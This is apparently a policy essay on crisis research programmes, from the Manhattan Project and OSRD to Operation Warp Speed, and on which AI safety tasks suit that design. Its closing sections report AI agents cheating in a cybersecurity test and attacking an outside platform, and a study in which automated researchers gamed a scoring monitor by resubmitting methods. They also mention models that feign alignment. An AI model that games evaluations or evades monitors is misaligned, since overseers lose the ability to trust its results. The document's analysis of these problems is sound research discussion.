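Britain's later effort to build an atomic bomb suggests that money and urgency mattered a great deal. Its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew a lot about the bomb's design. They still needed nearly six years, because the country was poor after the war, had to build its own reactors and was no longer fighting for survival.

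Germany started early but lacked firm direction, the opposite of the Soviet Union. Several groups of physicists worked on reactors, and two of them competed for the same small stocks of uranium and heavy water. Nobody had chosen the groups to cover different possibilities, so they were not parallel bets. In early 1941 an experiment with impure graphite suggested that graphite would not work in a reactor. The Germans then relied on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which Allied saboteurs and bombers attacked.

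In 1942 the German army concluded that an atomic bomb would not be ready in time and gave up control of the research. According to Gosling, the government never developed a coherent strategy. This is the best case for central direction, but Germany was also short of money, had driven out many of its best physicists and was under heavy bombing. Better coordination alone would probably not have given it a bomb.

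### Other countries' vaccines

The pandemic offers a better comparison, because every country faced the same virus in the same year.

| Place | Role of the state | First authorization for general use | Doses per 100 people by end of March 2021 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | A taskforce funded some developers and ordered seven vaccines | 2 December 2020 | 52 |
| United States | OWS funded or ordered six vaccines | 11 December 2020 | 45 |
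| European Union | The European Commission negotiated joint purchases | 21 December 2020 | 17 |
| China | The government chose five technologies, and state and private companies developed them | 30 December 2020 | 8 |
| Russia | A state institute developed the vaccine with money from a state fund | 11 August 2020 | 8 |

Russia was the first country to register a Covid-19 vaccine. It registered Sputnik V in August 2020, after testing it on 76 people and before the final trial had started. On 11 November, two days after Pfizer's announcement, the developers claimed 92 per cent efficacy based on only 20 cases. A fuller analysis in February 2021 also found about 92 per cent, though some outside scientists questioned the data. A state institute could therefore design a vaccine about as fast as the American companies. Russia had more trouble manufacturing the vaccine, because the second dose used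 a different virus from the first and was harder to produce. Many Russians also did not trust a vaccine that their government had approved so early.

China's programme was less centralized than people often assume. The government directed the effort firmly but backed five vaccine technologies. One of its two main vaccines came from state-owned Sinopharm and the other from Sinovac, a private company. Both used killed virus. Their final trials, held abroad because China had so few cases, gave weaker results than those of the mRNA vaccines. Sinopharm reported 79 per cent efficacy, and a Brazilian trial of the Sinovac vaccine found about 51 per cent.

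China was slow to vaccinate at first and then extremely fast. By the end of August 2021 it had given more than 2 billion doses, more per person than the United States, so which country looks faster depends on the date. Strong state direction seems to have been at least as good as the American programme at producing an established type of vaccine in huge quantities. The American programme did better at backing a new technology, and China did not approve its own mRNA vaccine until 2023.

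Britain's Vaccine Taskforce was the programme most similar to OWS. The government set it up in April 2020 and chose Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, to lead it. She reported directly to the prime minister. The taskforce ordered seven vaccines of four different types and helped pay for trials and factories. Britain gave its first dose on 8 December, six days before the United States, and then extended the gap between doses to up to 12 weeks so that more people could get a first dose quickly.

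The two hybrids at the top of the table are weaker evidence for the design than they appear, because they were not independent successes. Britain started with the same Pfizer vaccine as the United States, and the British taskforce had not developed it. The two programmes had early orders in common. Both reached agreement with Pfizer in July 2020, while the European Union signed its contract in November.

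Exports explain much of the European delay as well. By late March 2021 the European Union had exported about 77 million doses, including 21 million to Britain, and had given roughly as many to its own people. The United States kept almost all of its production at home. Part of America's apparent speed therefore came from having first claim on the supply, which helped Americans but did not produce any vaccine sooner for the world as a whole.

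### Hybrids that disappointed

People compare OWS with the Manhattan Project because both succeeded. A fair test has to include programmes with a similar design that failed. Suppose governments had run 20 hybrid programmes and five had been fast. A historian who studied only those five would find central direction and independent performers in every one, but would not learn that 15 other programmes had the same design and were not fast.

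The 1976 swine flu campaign was fast but turned out to be unnecessary. In February a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of an influenza virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Congress provided $135 million, and four companies made the vaccine. One company produced about two million doses against the wrong strain. Insurers refused to cover the companies, so Congress made the federal government responsible for claims.

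Vaccination began on 1 October, about six months after Ford's announcement. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the campaign in December, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated. They stopped it because the vaccine appeared to cause about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

As its supporters would expect, the design produced a large amount of vaccine in about half a year, partly because companies already made influenza vaccine every year. The failure was that officials committed to using the vaccine when they decided to make it, which Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticized in their review for the government. Officials could have stockpiled it and waited for signs that the virus was spreading. A programme built for speed needs someone who can stop it if its premise turns out to be wrong.

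The War on Cancer had almost the reverse problem. In January 1971 President Richard Nixon called for the kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken men to the moon. Congress passed the National Cancer Act that December, and the National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled over the next six years. Some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976, but the US death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, in large part because fewer people smoke.

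Most of the institute's money went to research that scientists proposed themselves, so the campaign as a whole was a loose kind of hybrid. One part of it, the Special Virus Cancer Program, was much closer to the wartime design. It used contracts to direct universities and companies toward finding viruses that cause cancer in humans. Although the programme had managers and money, it found little that could help patients at the time, because it was based on a mistaken idea about the disease. Viruses cause only a minority of human cancers. The programme's methods later helped scientists to identify HIV.

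OSRD had disappointments besides synthetic penicillin. According to Gross and Sampat, its malaria programme produced a new drug, chloroquine, which became a revolutionary treatment after the war but came too late for the soldiers, who relied on the older atabrine.

Officials misjudged the threat in 1976, and the cancer programmes lacked the science they needed. None of these failures looks like a failure of coordination. Central direction can't make up for misjudgment or missing science, and it can make misjudgment more expensive.

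### How much weight the cases can bear

Historians have only a handful of programmes to study, and they can't see how each would have gone under a different design. Governments also don't choose the hybrid design at random. They tend to adopt it when a threat is severe, money is plentiful and experts believe that a solution is close. Each of those conditions would speed up research under any design, so even a long list of fast hybrid programmes would leave the cause of their speed uncertain.

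Comparisons within a single programme are more convincing, because more of the circumstances stay the same. Moderna and Pfizer shared a technology, a regulator and a pandemic. The bomb project had the same scientists before and after Groves arrived. OSRD did radar research mostly in one laboratory and malaria research in dozens, and the radar research produced more during the war. This counts against the idea that more performers always means more speed, although radar was also the more mature science.

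The evidence is therefore stronger for some parts of the hybrid design than for the whole. It supports placing orders early, building factories early and having a commander who can settle disputes, but a purely centralized programme could do the same. Independent organizations seem to help most when nobody knows which approach will work, as with the bomb in 1942 and mRNA vaccines in 2020. When the approach is known, as it was for the Soviet bomb and China's killed-virus vaccines, a state can do without much of that independence.

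Gross and Sampat are careful about applying the wartime model elsewhere. OSRD had an effectively unrestricted budget, and the armed services both gave it problems to solve and were its main customer. Climate change has neither feature. Climate technologies have to suit countless private users around the world, many of whom own equipment they would rather not replace. The pandemic was closer to the wartime case, but the politics were more divided and companies played a larger part in implementing solutions.

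Gross and Sampat also point out that OSRD concentrated on applied work, because Conant believed that basic research should be done before a crisis. In his 1945 report on peacetime science, Bush warned against simply carrying over "the methods which work in wartime". Gross and Sampat conclude that the model is most relevant to acute crises, in which a solution is urgent and the research can draw on existing knowledge.

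## Secrecy, favouritism and ending the emergency

Crisis programmes save time partly by skipping the ordinary checks on public spending. Open competition for contracts, public debates and detailed accounts take months, but they let outsiders find out who is getting the money and why. D'Souza and colleagues accept that Operation Warp Speed (OWS) had fewer of the usual protections against waste, fraud and abuse, and count this as a risk of copying it.

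### Where OSRD's money went

A few places received most of OSRD's money. Gross and Sampat compiled its contracts and found that nine states and the District of Columbia received 94 per cent of the money for weapons research and 89 per cent of that for medicine. Massachusetts alone received almost a third of the weapons money. Ten universities received 61.5 per cent of OSRD's research spending, while the top ten firms received 12.5 per cent.

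Two projects account for much of this. About 94 per cent of MIT's money went to its radar laboratory, and 95 per cent of the California Institute of Technology's went to rockets and guided missiles. Together the two projects took about 37 per cent of OSRD's research spending. Even without them, the same ten universities received about 38 per cent of the rest.

OSRD's leaders had expected criticism like Senator Kilgore's. Irvin Stewart, the agency's executive secretary, later answered that the need for speed "hung like a sword over the head of the Committee", which therefore chose institutions that already had the people and equipment. He added that OSRD could spread contracts more widely when a problem was less urgent or easy to divide. In chemical warfare, for example, one chemist with a few assistants could often work on a problem independently.

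Stewart's defence is convincing for radar in 1940, when setting up a new laboratory in every region would have delayed the work by months. It is harder to assess for the war as a whole, because nobody knows what the neglected institutions would have produced.

The choices also had effects long after the war. Gross and Sampat found that OSRD's spending helped technology hubs grow around the country. An article from AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that federal research money is still concentrated in a few regions and that Kilgore's views on geography deserve fair consideration.

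Bush, who had distributed the wartime money, was also able to frame the debate over peacetime policy. In 1944 Roosevelt publicly asked him what the wartime experience could teach the country about supporting science. Bush and other advisers had drafted the request, partly to counter Kilgore's bills. Congress still did not adopt many of Bush's recommendations.

### How Congress paid for the bomb

At first the Roosevelt administration paid for the atomic bomb with money Congress had approved under other headings, such as the Army Corps of Engineers budget. By 1944 that was no longer enough. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson explains how congressional leaders put $800 million for the bomb into a military spending bill, under the heading "expediting production". That was more than a third of the project's eventual cost. Only seven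 or eight members of Congress knew what the money was for, and Edmondson found no sign in the floor debates that anyone else asked.

In March 1941 the Senate created a committee under Harry Truman to examine defence contracts. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office, Truman worried that the contracts would make "the big men bigger" and drive small firms out of business. In June 1943 his committee began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, where the Army was building the Hanford plutonium plant. According to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked Truman to leave the site out of his investigation. Truman agreed, on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility. Truman did not learn that the Manhattan Project existed until he became president in April 1945.

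By then the project was too large to hide completely. Stimson's deputy, Robert Patterson, told him in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that it employed 120,000 people and that members of Congress were hearing rumours of great waste. Patterson had recently told a House subcommittee, in a closed session, that the project had cost $1.2 billion, and had then declined to answer several other questions. Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

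Patterson said in his defence that the president had ordered the work, that Bush and the country's most capable companies supported it, and that public discussion would be dangerous. He also told Engel that he did not know what the project was making, even though he was asking Congress to fund it.

Patterson recommended showing Engel roughly how much the Army had spent on land, housing and roads, and letting four trusted members of Congress visit the main sites. Engel and a few colleagues visited Oak Ridge after Roosevelt's death. Groves later wrote that they were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money, but Edmondson warns that some of Groves's statements should be treated with caution.

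The Army had good reason to hide the bomb's design and purpose from Germany. But Soviet spies penetrated the project, and Stalin knew about the bomb while the Senate's main investigator of military waste did not. Patterson's proposal also suggests that the Army could have allowed more scrutiny without giving away the secret. An auditor can check whether the government overpaid for houses and roads without knowing what the residents are building.

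### What auditors found in the vaccine agreements

OWS did not hide its purpose from Congress, but it also used money that Congress had provided for other things. D'Souza and colleagues report that the government moved $6 billion to OWS from the national stockpile of emergency medical supplies and $700 million from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

The flexible contracts that helped OWS move quickly also made its spending harder to follow. In March 2020, Congress loosened the rules on who could approve some of these agreements and what agencies had to report to Congress. GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) found that three departments had committed at least $12.5 billion through such agreements by March 2021, including $8.9 billion through seven vaccine agreements.

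The departments had failed to label at least $1.6 billion of the total as COVID-19 spending in the federal contract database, which was the only way for Congress and the public to follow these agreements. The database also listed $7.2 billion as going to a single firm, Advanced Technology International. That firm managed a consortium of contractors and passed nearly all the money to five drug companies, which the database did not show as recipients. Each received between $450 million and $2 billion.

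These findings concern poor records and weak oversight. They are not evidence that anyone stole money, but poor records make theft and favouritism harder to detect. GAO also warned that a private management firm may do work close to awarding contracts, which could give the firm improper influence over government decisions.

The Defense Department replied that the pandemic was unusual and that it was unlikely to use such agreements in future emergencies. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2021) reports that the department therefore saw no reason to spend money on changing the database. This defence is weak because officials had told GAO that speed was a major reason for using the agreements, and the next emergency will need speed too.

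GAO made 14 recommendations and has closed 12 of them. Since June 2022, agencies have been able to record which companies do the work under a consortium. Four other recommendations only asked agencies to consider a better way to track emergency agreements. Officials met and saw no need for one, and GAO closed those four. The two still open concern the oversight of management firms. The Defense Department planned to address its part in 2026, five years after the audit.

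### Moncef Slaoui's shares

Besides his years at GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), Slaoui had been a director of Moderna. KFF Health News found that he received options on 18,270 more Moderna shares 13 days after the company won its federal development award in April 2020. When he joined OWS in May, he had options on about 156,000 shares, worth about $10 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (2020).

Federal officials normally have to disclose their finances and sell investments related to their work. Slaoui said he would not take the job on those terms. ProPublica reports that the administration therefore treated him as a contractor, so the same ethics rules did not apply to him. He left Moderna's board and sold his stake for about $12 million, but he kept about $10 million in GSK shares, which he called his retirement money.

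In July 2020 GSK and its partner Sanofi won a vaccine deal worth up to $2.1 billion. FDAnews' *Coronavirus Subcommittee Seeks Answers on Warp Speed Conflicts of Interests* reported that a House subcommittee then asked about Slaoui's shares and about two former Pfizer executives hired through the same contractor. Public Citizen's *HHS Feels Heat on Vaccine Development Conflicts of Interest* argued that Slaoui was doing a government employee's job and should follow the same rules. The group had first complained to the health department's inspector general in May, without result.

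The administration defended Slaoui by saying he had given up any improper gain. WNYC's *After Months Of Questions, A Key Operation Warp Speed Adviser's Contract Emerges* reports that he promised to donate to cancer research whatever his Moderna shares had gained between the eve of his appointment and their sale. If his GSK shares rose by more than an index of drug company shares while he was at OWS, he would give the difference to the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

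The GSK promise took away Slaoui's extra profit if GSK did better than other drug companies, but he would still lose money if GSK did worse. He therefore still had a financial reason to protect the company.

No public evidence shows that the shares affected his advice, and there was a good scientific case for including a protein vaccine like GSK's. But ethics rules exist because outsiders usually can't tell why an adviser preferred one company. A programme that needs industry experts could compensate them for selling their shares, or keep them out of decisions about their former employers.

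### Who profited from public research

Moderna's first federal order cost up to $15.25 a dose. When the company began selling its vaccine commercially in the United States in 2023, it set a list price of nearly $130, and Pfizer's was about $120. Senator Bernie Sanders argued that taxpayers who had helped develop Moderna's vaccine should not have to pay so much for it. Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, replied that the company now had a much smaller market and had to pay for distribution and single-dose packaging.

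Those costs were real but unlikely to explain an eightfold increase. During the emergency, the government had bought all the doses in bulk and could bargain over the price, but it had not used its early funding to limit what Moderna could charge later. A high price in 2020 could have encouraged companies to build capacity sooner, but that argument was much weaker by 2023.

Moderna and NIH also disagreed about who had invented part of the vaccine. NIH said three of its scientists had helped design the genetic sequence and should be named on the main patent application. Moderna said its own scientists had designed the sequence alone, then dropped the application in December 2021 to allow more time for talks. In February 2023 the company announced that it had paid $400 million for a licence to the government's separate technique for stabilizing the spike protein. That was about 1 per cent of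 the roughly $36 billion it had earned from the vaccine in 2021 and 2022.

In 2023 the US government gave Regeneron $326 million to develop a COVID-19 antibody treatment, on condition that the US list price would be no higher than in comparable countries. Regeneron accepted, but a company with a strong bargaining position, such as Pfizer in 2020, might have refused.

### OSRD closes and the atomic programme stays

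Bush had always meant OSRD to be temporary. According to a history from the National Academies Press, the War and Navy Departments knew it would end automatically with the war and worried about losing its scientists. In April 1944 they called together forty senior military officials to discuss how to keep the scientists.

When OSRD closed, much of its work continued elsewhere, with NIH taking over medical research and the armed forces taking over weapons research. As the agency shut down, Time reported that university scientists were beginning to get money from the Army and Navy. The Navy admitted to contracts worth $600,000 with MIT and $350,000 with the University of Chicago, but nobody would disclose the total. Closing OSRD ended one group's control over wartime research, but the military continued to influence science.

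The atomic programme could not close so easily, because someone had to guard the plants, the bombs and the material. The first peacetime plan, the May-Johnson bill of October 1945, would have given a new commission sweeping powers. Gosling writes that Groves, Bush and Conant defended those powers as the only way to prevent misuse, while many of the project's scientists objected to the bill. Senator Brien McMahon then proposed an alternative with more civilian control. Gosling says Groves opposed it because he thought its security rules were too weak and the military's role too small.

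Congress passed a compromise law in 1946. A civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over in January 1947, but the law made almost all information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless the commission chose to release it. The commission built many more weapons and, from 1950, developed the hydrogen bomb. Edmondson cites the reporter Tim Weiner, who traces the "black budget", the part of US spending that the government keeps secret, to the Manhattan Project's $800 million in 1944.

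Some of this secrecy protected the programme rather than the country. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then the commission injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to study what it did in the body. Almost none had given informed consent. In April 1947 a commission official ordered that documents about human experiments stay secret if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. Most of the patients remained anonymous until the 1990s.

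The Atomic Energy Commission also had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, two conflicting jobs, until Congress split it up in 1974. The Soviet bomb of 1949 gave the United States a reason to keep a permanent weapons programme, but it did not justify hiding medical experiments or giving one agency both jobs. Critics of a single national AI project fear a similar concentration of power.

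### From many vaccines to one platform

The United States kept funding several kinds of COVID-19 vaccine for a while after OWS. In April 2023 the Biden administration announced Project NextGen, with $5 billion for new antibody treatments and for vaccines that would last longer, protect against more variants or block infection better. Its projects included nasal vaccines and a vaccine pill from Vaxart, which won an award of up to $453 million.

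In May 2025 the Trump administration's health department, led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced Generation Gold Standard, a $500 million programme to develop universal vaccines against influenza and coronaviruses, and redirected money from Project NextGen to pay for it. The programme relies on a single platform, which uses whole viruses inactivated with a chemical called beta-propiolactone.

The scientific case for the platform is reasonable. A whole-virus vaccine exposes the immune system to many proteins, so a change in one of them may weaken it less than changes in the spike protein weakened the spike-based OWS vaccines. The department also said that the government's ownership of the technology would avoid commercial conflicts of interest.

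But government ownership still left some conflicts of interest. NIH scientists had developed the platform, and two of them, Matthew Memoli and Jeffery Taubenberger, held senior positions at NIH when the department chose it. The government was now setting the goal, paying for the work and developing the vaccine in its own laboratories, which was close to pure centralization, the way NIH had worked in the 1930s.

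Also in May, the department cancelled an award of about $590 million to Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other dangerous kinds of influenza. In August it announced that it would wind down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million, though a few late-stage contracts could continue. Kennedy said that mRNA vaccines did not protect effectively against upper respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu.

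He had a point about infection, since that protection fades within months and new variants weaken it further. But the COVID-19 vaccines had done much better at preventing severe illness and death, and companies can redesign an mRNA vaccine quickly when a new virus appears. No large trial had yet shown that the whole-virus platform was better at preventing infection or severe illness. A funder should drop projects that fail, but here the funder dropped several before comparing them with the one it kept.

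The economists' vaccine model from 2020 gives a rough idea of what a single platform can cost. It assumed a 10 per cent chance that no vaccine would work and a 20 per cent chance that an established platform would fail. With only one platform, the chance of success can't exceed

*0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent*,

however many vaccines the government funds on it. A second platform that is just as reliable raises the limit to

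*0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) = 86 per cent*.

Those odds were for COVID-19, and a universal vaccine is harder to make, but the same reasoning applies.

OWS helped turn mRNA from a long shot into the main American vaccine technology. Five years later, the same department could withdraw its support within a few months. Federal contracts usually let the government end a project for its own convenience, without proving that the work has failed. This helps a programme move money quickly to better projects, but it also lets new leaders abandon a whole technology.

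### Checks that worked, and their limits

OSRD's expiry date worked because it applied to the whole agency and the agency's leaders wanted to close it. A date is a weaker check when officials can easily extend it. In December 2024 the health department extended the legal protection for makers of COVID-19 vaccines to the end of 2029, more than six years after the public health emergency ended. A law could require Congress to vote on each extension.

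Outside auditors also had some success. GAO's work led to better records of who receives federal money, but these came too late to trace most of the spending on the first vaccines. Auditors would be more useful if they had access from the start, with security clearances where necessary. That would also have answered much of Engel's objection in 1945.

The Food and Drug Administration's independence mattered most in the autumn of 2020, when the agency kept its safety standard despite pressure from the president, but that independence was never guaranteed. In March 2025 Peter Marks, the agency's head of vaccines, resigned under pressure from the department led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. In June Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. Fixed terms, and a rule that officials can remove advisers only for misconduct, would make such changes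 harder.

Working with several companies protected Operation Warp Speed when individual companies failed, but it gave the mRNA projects little protection in 2025, because they depended on the same funder. Moderna found another funder for its bird flu vaccine in December 2025, when the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international partnership backed by several governments and charities, agreed to provide up to $54 million for the final trial.

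## Which AI safety tasks fit the design

Crisis programmes weaken accountability, so governments should use them only for problems they have a good chance of solving. AI safety covers several different tasks, from making models behave as people intend to getting rival companies to hold back. The hybrid design suits some of these tasks well and others hardly at all.

### What the successful programmes had in common

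The historical programmes did best when five conditions held:

- The government could describe the product it wanted, such as 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine.
- Outsiders trusted the test of success. The vaccine trials counted cases of illness under rules fixed in advance, and nobody could argue with the explosion in New Mexico.
- The approaches could fail for different reasons, as the uranium and plutonium routes could.
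- Someone was ready to buy the product and use it, as the armed forces were with radar.
- A failed attempt harmed few people. The cancelled centrifuge plant cost money and time, and a vaccine that failed its trial never reached the public.

This list comes from a few cases, some of which did not meet every condition. The Manhattan Project, for instance, began without a precise description of its product.

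The last two conditions are especially hard to meet in AI safety. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many of the harms fall on people who are neither developers nor customers, so companies may have too little reason to pay to prevent them. A government or a charity would often have to be the buyer. Failed attempts can also do damage outside the laboratory. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which AI agents cheated to get a good score and attacked Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models.

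### One success or one failure

Adding another vaccine company makes success more likely, but adding another AI developer can make disaster more likely. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, explained the general difference. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer pointed out that it can also equal the largest single contribution (a best-shot task) or the smallest (a weakest-link task). If *xᵢ* is the contribution of participant *i* and *X* is what society gets, the two rules are

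*best shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ)*

*weakest link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ)*.

Finding a vaccine is a best-shot task, because only one attempt has to succeed. Avoiding an AI catastrophe may be a weakest-link task, because a single failure could cause one.

Suppose five frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, each have a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a catastrophe. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all five avoid one is

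*0.95⁵ = 77 per cent*.

| Number of participants | At least one succeeds, at 20% each | All avoid catastrophe, at 95% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 95% |
| 2 | 36% | 90% |
| 5 | 67% | 77% |
| 10 | 89% | 60% |
| 20 | 99% | 36% |

The 95 per cent figure is only an example, but the two kinds of task call for spending money in different places. A vaccine programme can ignore its weakest companies once others have succeeded. Suppose instead that four AI developers are each 99 per cent likely to avoid a catastrophe and a fifth is only 80 per cent likely. The joint chance is again 77 per cent. Eliminating the risk from the four careful developers would raise it to 80 per cent, while improving the careless one from 80 to 90 per cent would raise it to 86 per cent.

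A shared weakness lowers the chance that at least one vaccine succeeds, but correlation between AI developers raises the chance that all of them avoid a catastrophe. If five developers, each with a 95 per cent chance of avoiding one, always succeeded or failed together, the overall chance of avoiding a catastrophe would rise from 77 to 95 per cent. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that the safety of different developers' systems can be correlated even if nobody coordinates them. Common standards would increase this correlation, but they would help only if they did not make each developer less safe.

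Best-shot tasks also tempt people to free ride, that is, to leave the effort to others, more than weakest-link tasks do. Everyone in a best-shot task has a reason to wait for someone else to succeed, but waiting achieves nothing in a weakest-link task because no one else can make up for a missing contribution. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found that people in experiments behaved much as this theory predicts.

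This is a good reason for public funding of best-shot research, but the result for weakest-link tasks is less reassuring for AI. In the simple theory, nobody gains by contributing less than the others, whereas an AI developer may gain by being less careful than its rivals. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a race in which each competitor chooses its level of safety, and more safety means slower progress. Each can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Real companies also face laws, customers and their own employees, so the model describes a pressure on them more than it predicts what they will do.

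On these grounds, six AI safety tasks compare roughly as follows.

| Task | Likely buyer | Performers | What would count as success | Effect of having more performers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Governments, charities, developers | Developers, universities, nonprofit laboratories | A method that keeps models safe in situations unlike their training | Helps if the methods rest on different assumptions |
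| Evaluation methods | Governments, developers | Universities, independent testing groups | Tests that find hidden faults and predict behaviour after release | Helps if developers cannot pick the easiest test |
| Protection of model weights | Developers, with government support | Security, chip and cloud companies | Expert attackers fail to steal a model | Helps in designing defences, harms if more sites hold the model |
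| Defensive cyber and biosecurity tools | Governments, hospitals, utilities | Software, drug and equipment companies, universities | Fewer successful attacks or infections | Helps |
| Verification of agreements | The governments that sign | Chip makers, universities, government laboratories | Inspectors catch staged violations without learning secrets | Helps until the parties have to agree on one method |
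| Restraint in training | No ordinary buyer | Every frontier developer | Nobody goes past the agreed limit | Harms |

### Ten methods that share an assumption

Alignment research looks like a best-shot task, since one reliable method could serve every developer. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said the stakes were high enough to "try multiple approaches". Trying several helps more if they fail for different reasons.

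The following numbers are illustrative. A funder backs ten alignment methods, each with a 20 per cent chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 89 per cent. But suppose that all ten rest on the same assumption, which has an even chance of being false. Each method works 40 per cent of the time if the assumption holds and never if it doesn't, so its own chance is still 20 per cent. The chance that at least one works is now

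*0.5 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰) ≈ 50 per cent*.

An eleventh method of the same kind would add about a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of success. A method that did not need the assumption would add five points, even with only a 10 per cent chance of working. The funder could also divide the original ten methods evenly between two unrelated assumptions, each as likely to hold as the original one, which would raise the chance of success to 71 per cent.

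*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) looks for shared weaknesses of this kind by comparing seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capability or a model that only pretends to be aligned during training. Three of the techniques that are easiest to adopt share almost all their weaknesses. They are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people prefer; a version that replaces the people with an AI model; and the use of a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three build on the same standard training process and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one.

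Six of the seven techniques could also fail if a model behaved well in situations like its training but dangerously in others. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests more on argument than on experiments. But Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, raised a similar concern in June 2026. He told Tom Reed that the leading companies had broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and that nobody had a strong argument that the plans would work.

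The two techniques with the fewest weaknesses in Dung and Mai's comparison are expensive. Scientist AI would explain and predict without pursuing goals, and would probably be less capable than ordinary models for some time. In iterated distillation and amplification, people break hard tasks into parts that weaker AI systems can do, then train a stronger system on the combined results. Dung and Mai doubt that private developers would accept the expense and risk falling behind, and think a publicly funded programme would be better placed to do so. The same reasoning supports using public money for vaccine technologies that companies avoid.

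Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on AI policy, told Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that he wanted to halt work on aligning superintelligent systems with "their creators' goals", because he worries about a few companies gaining enormous power. His objection is a reason for a public programme to ask whose intentions a method would serve. It applies less to research on detecting dangerous behaviour, which would help outsiders supervise the companies.

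A funder of alignment research also has to be able to tell which methods work. Suppose two of ten methods work, and a test passes both along with two of the eight that don't. A developer that picks at random one of the four that passed has an even chance of picking one that doesn't work. Funding more methods of the same quality would not improve those odds, but a better test would.

### Automated researchers and ten known failures

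Where good tests exist, AI systems can now do much of the searching for methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study, set AI agents to work on ten failures that researchers can already measure:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks, in which a model obeys a harmful request in disguise
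- prompt injection, in which it follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a given source does not support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of a goal instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring model checked the agent's code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using the test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate evaluator scored that model on three to five standard benchmarks. The agents posted their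 results and code for the others to use.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

*share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)*.

For example, a model that went from 60 to 80 per cent would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

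For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They reduced the bad behaviour in almost all simulated conversations in which another AI tool tried to provoke it. In an early trial closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

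Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning automated method was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that their volunteers may not represent the strongest alignment researchers.

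Cheap automated research makes it possible to try many more approaches, but they may not be independent. The five agents were more like five teams inside one company than five vaccine companies, because they used the same model, read the same survey and tended to settle on the same approach. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on better answers that it had produced itself. On power seeking, 95 per cent taught the model to prefer one answer over another.

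Sharing results seemed to help. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum in a test on sycophancy, the proportion of the gap closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent, though they ran each version only once.

Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and the methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured. They caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by luck. None of those attempts became a reported result, but the researchers warn that an agent that tried harder to get a high score might evade the checks.

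### Known failures as an endpoint

Doctors sometimes run trials with a surrogate endpoint, such as antibody levels, because they get an answer sooner than by waiting to see who falls ill. A surrogate is useful only if it predicts the outcome patients care about. A benchmark score is a surrogate for safe behaviour in the world. Developers can check how well it predicts the behaviour of today's models after release, but with a much more powerful system they might discover too late that it predicts poorly.

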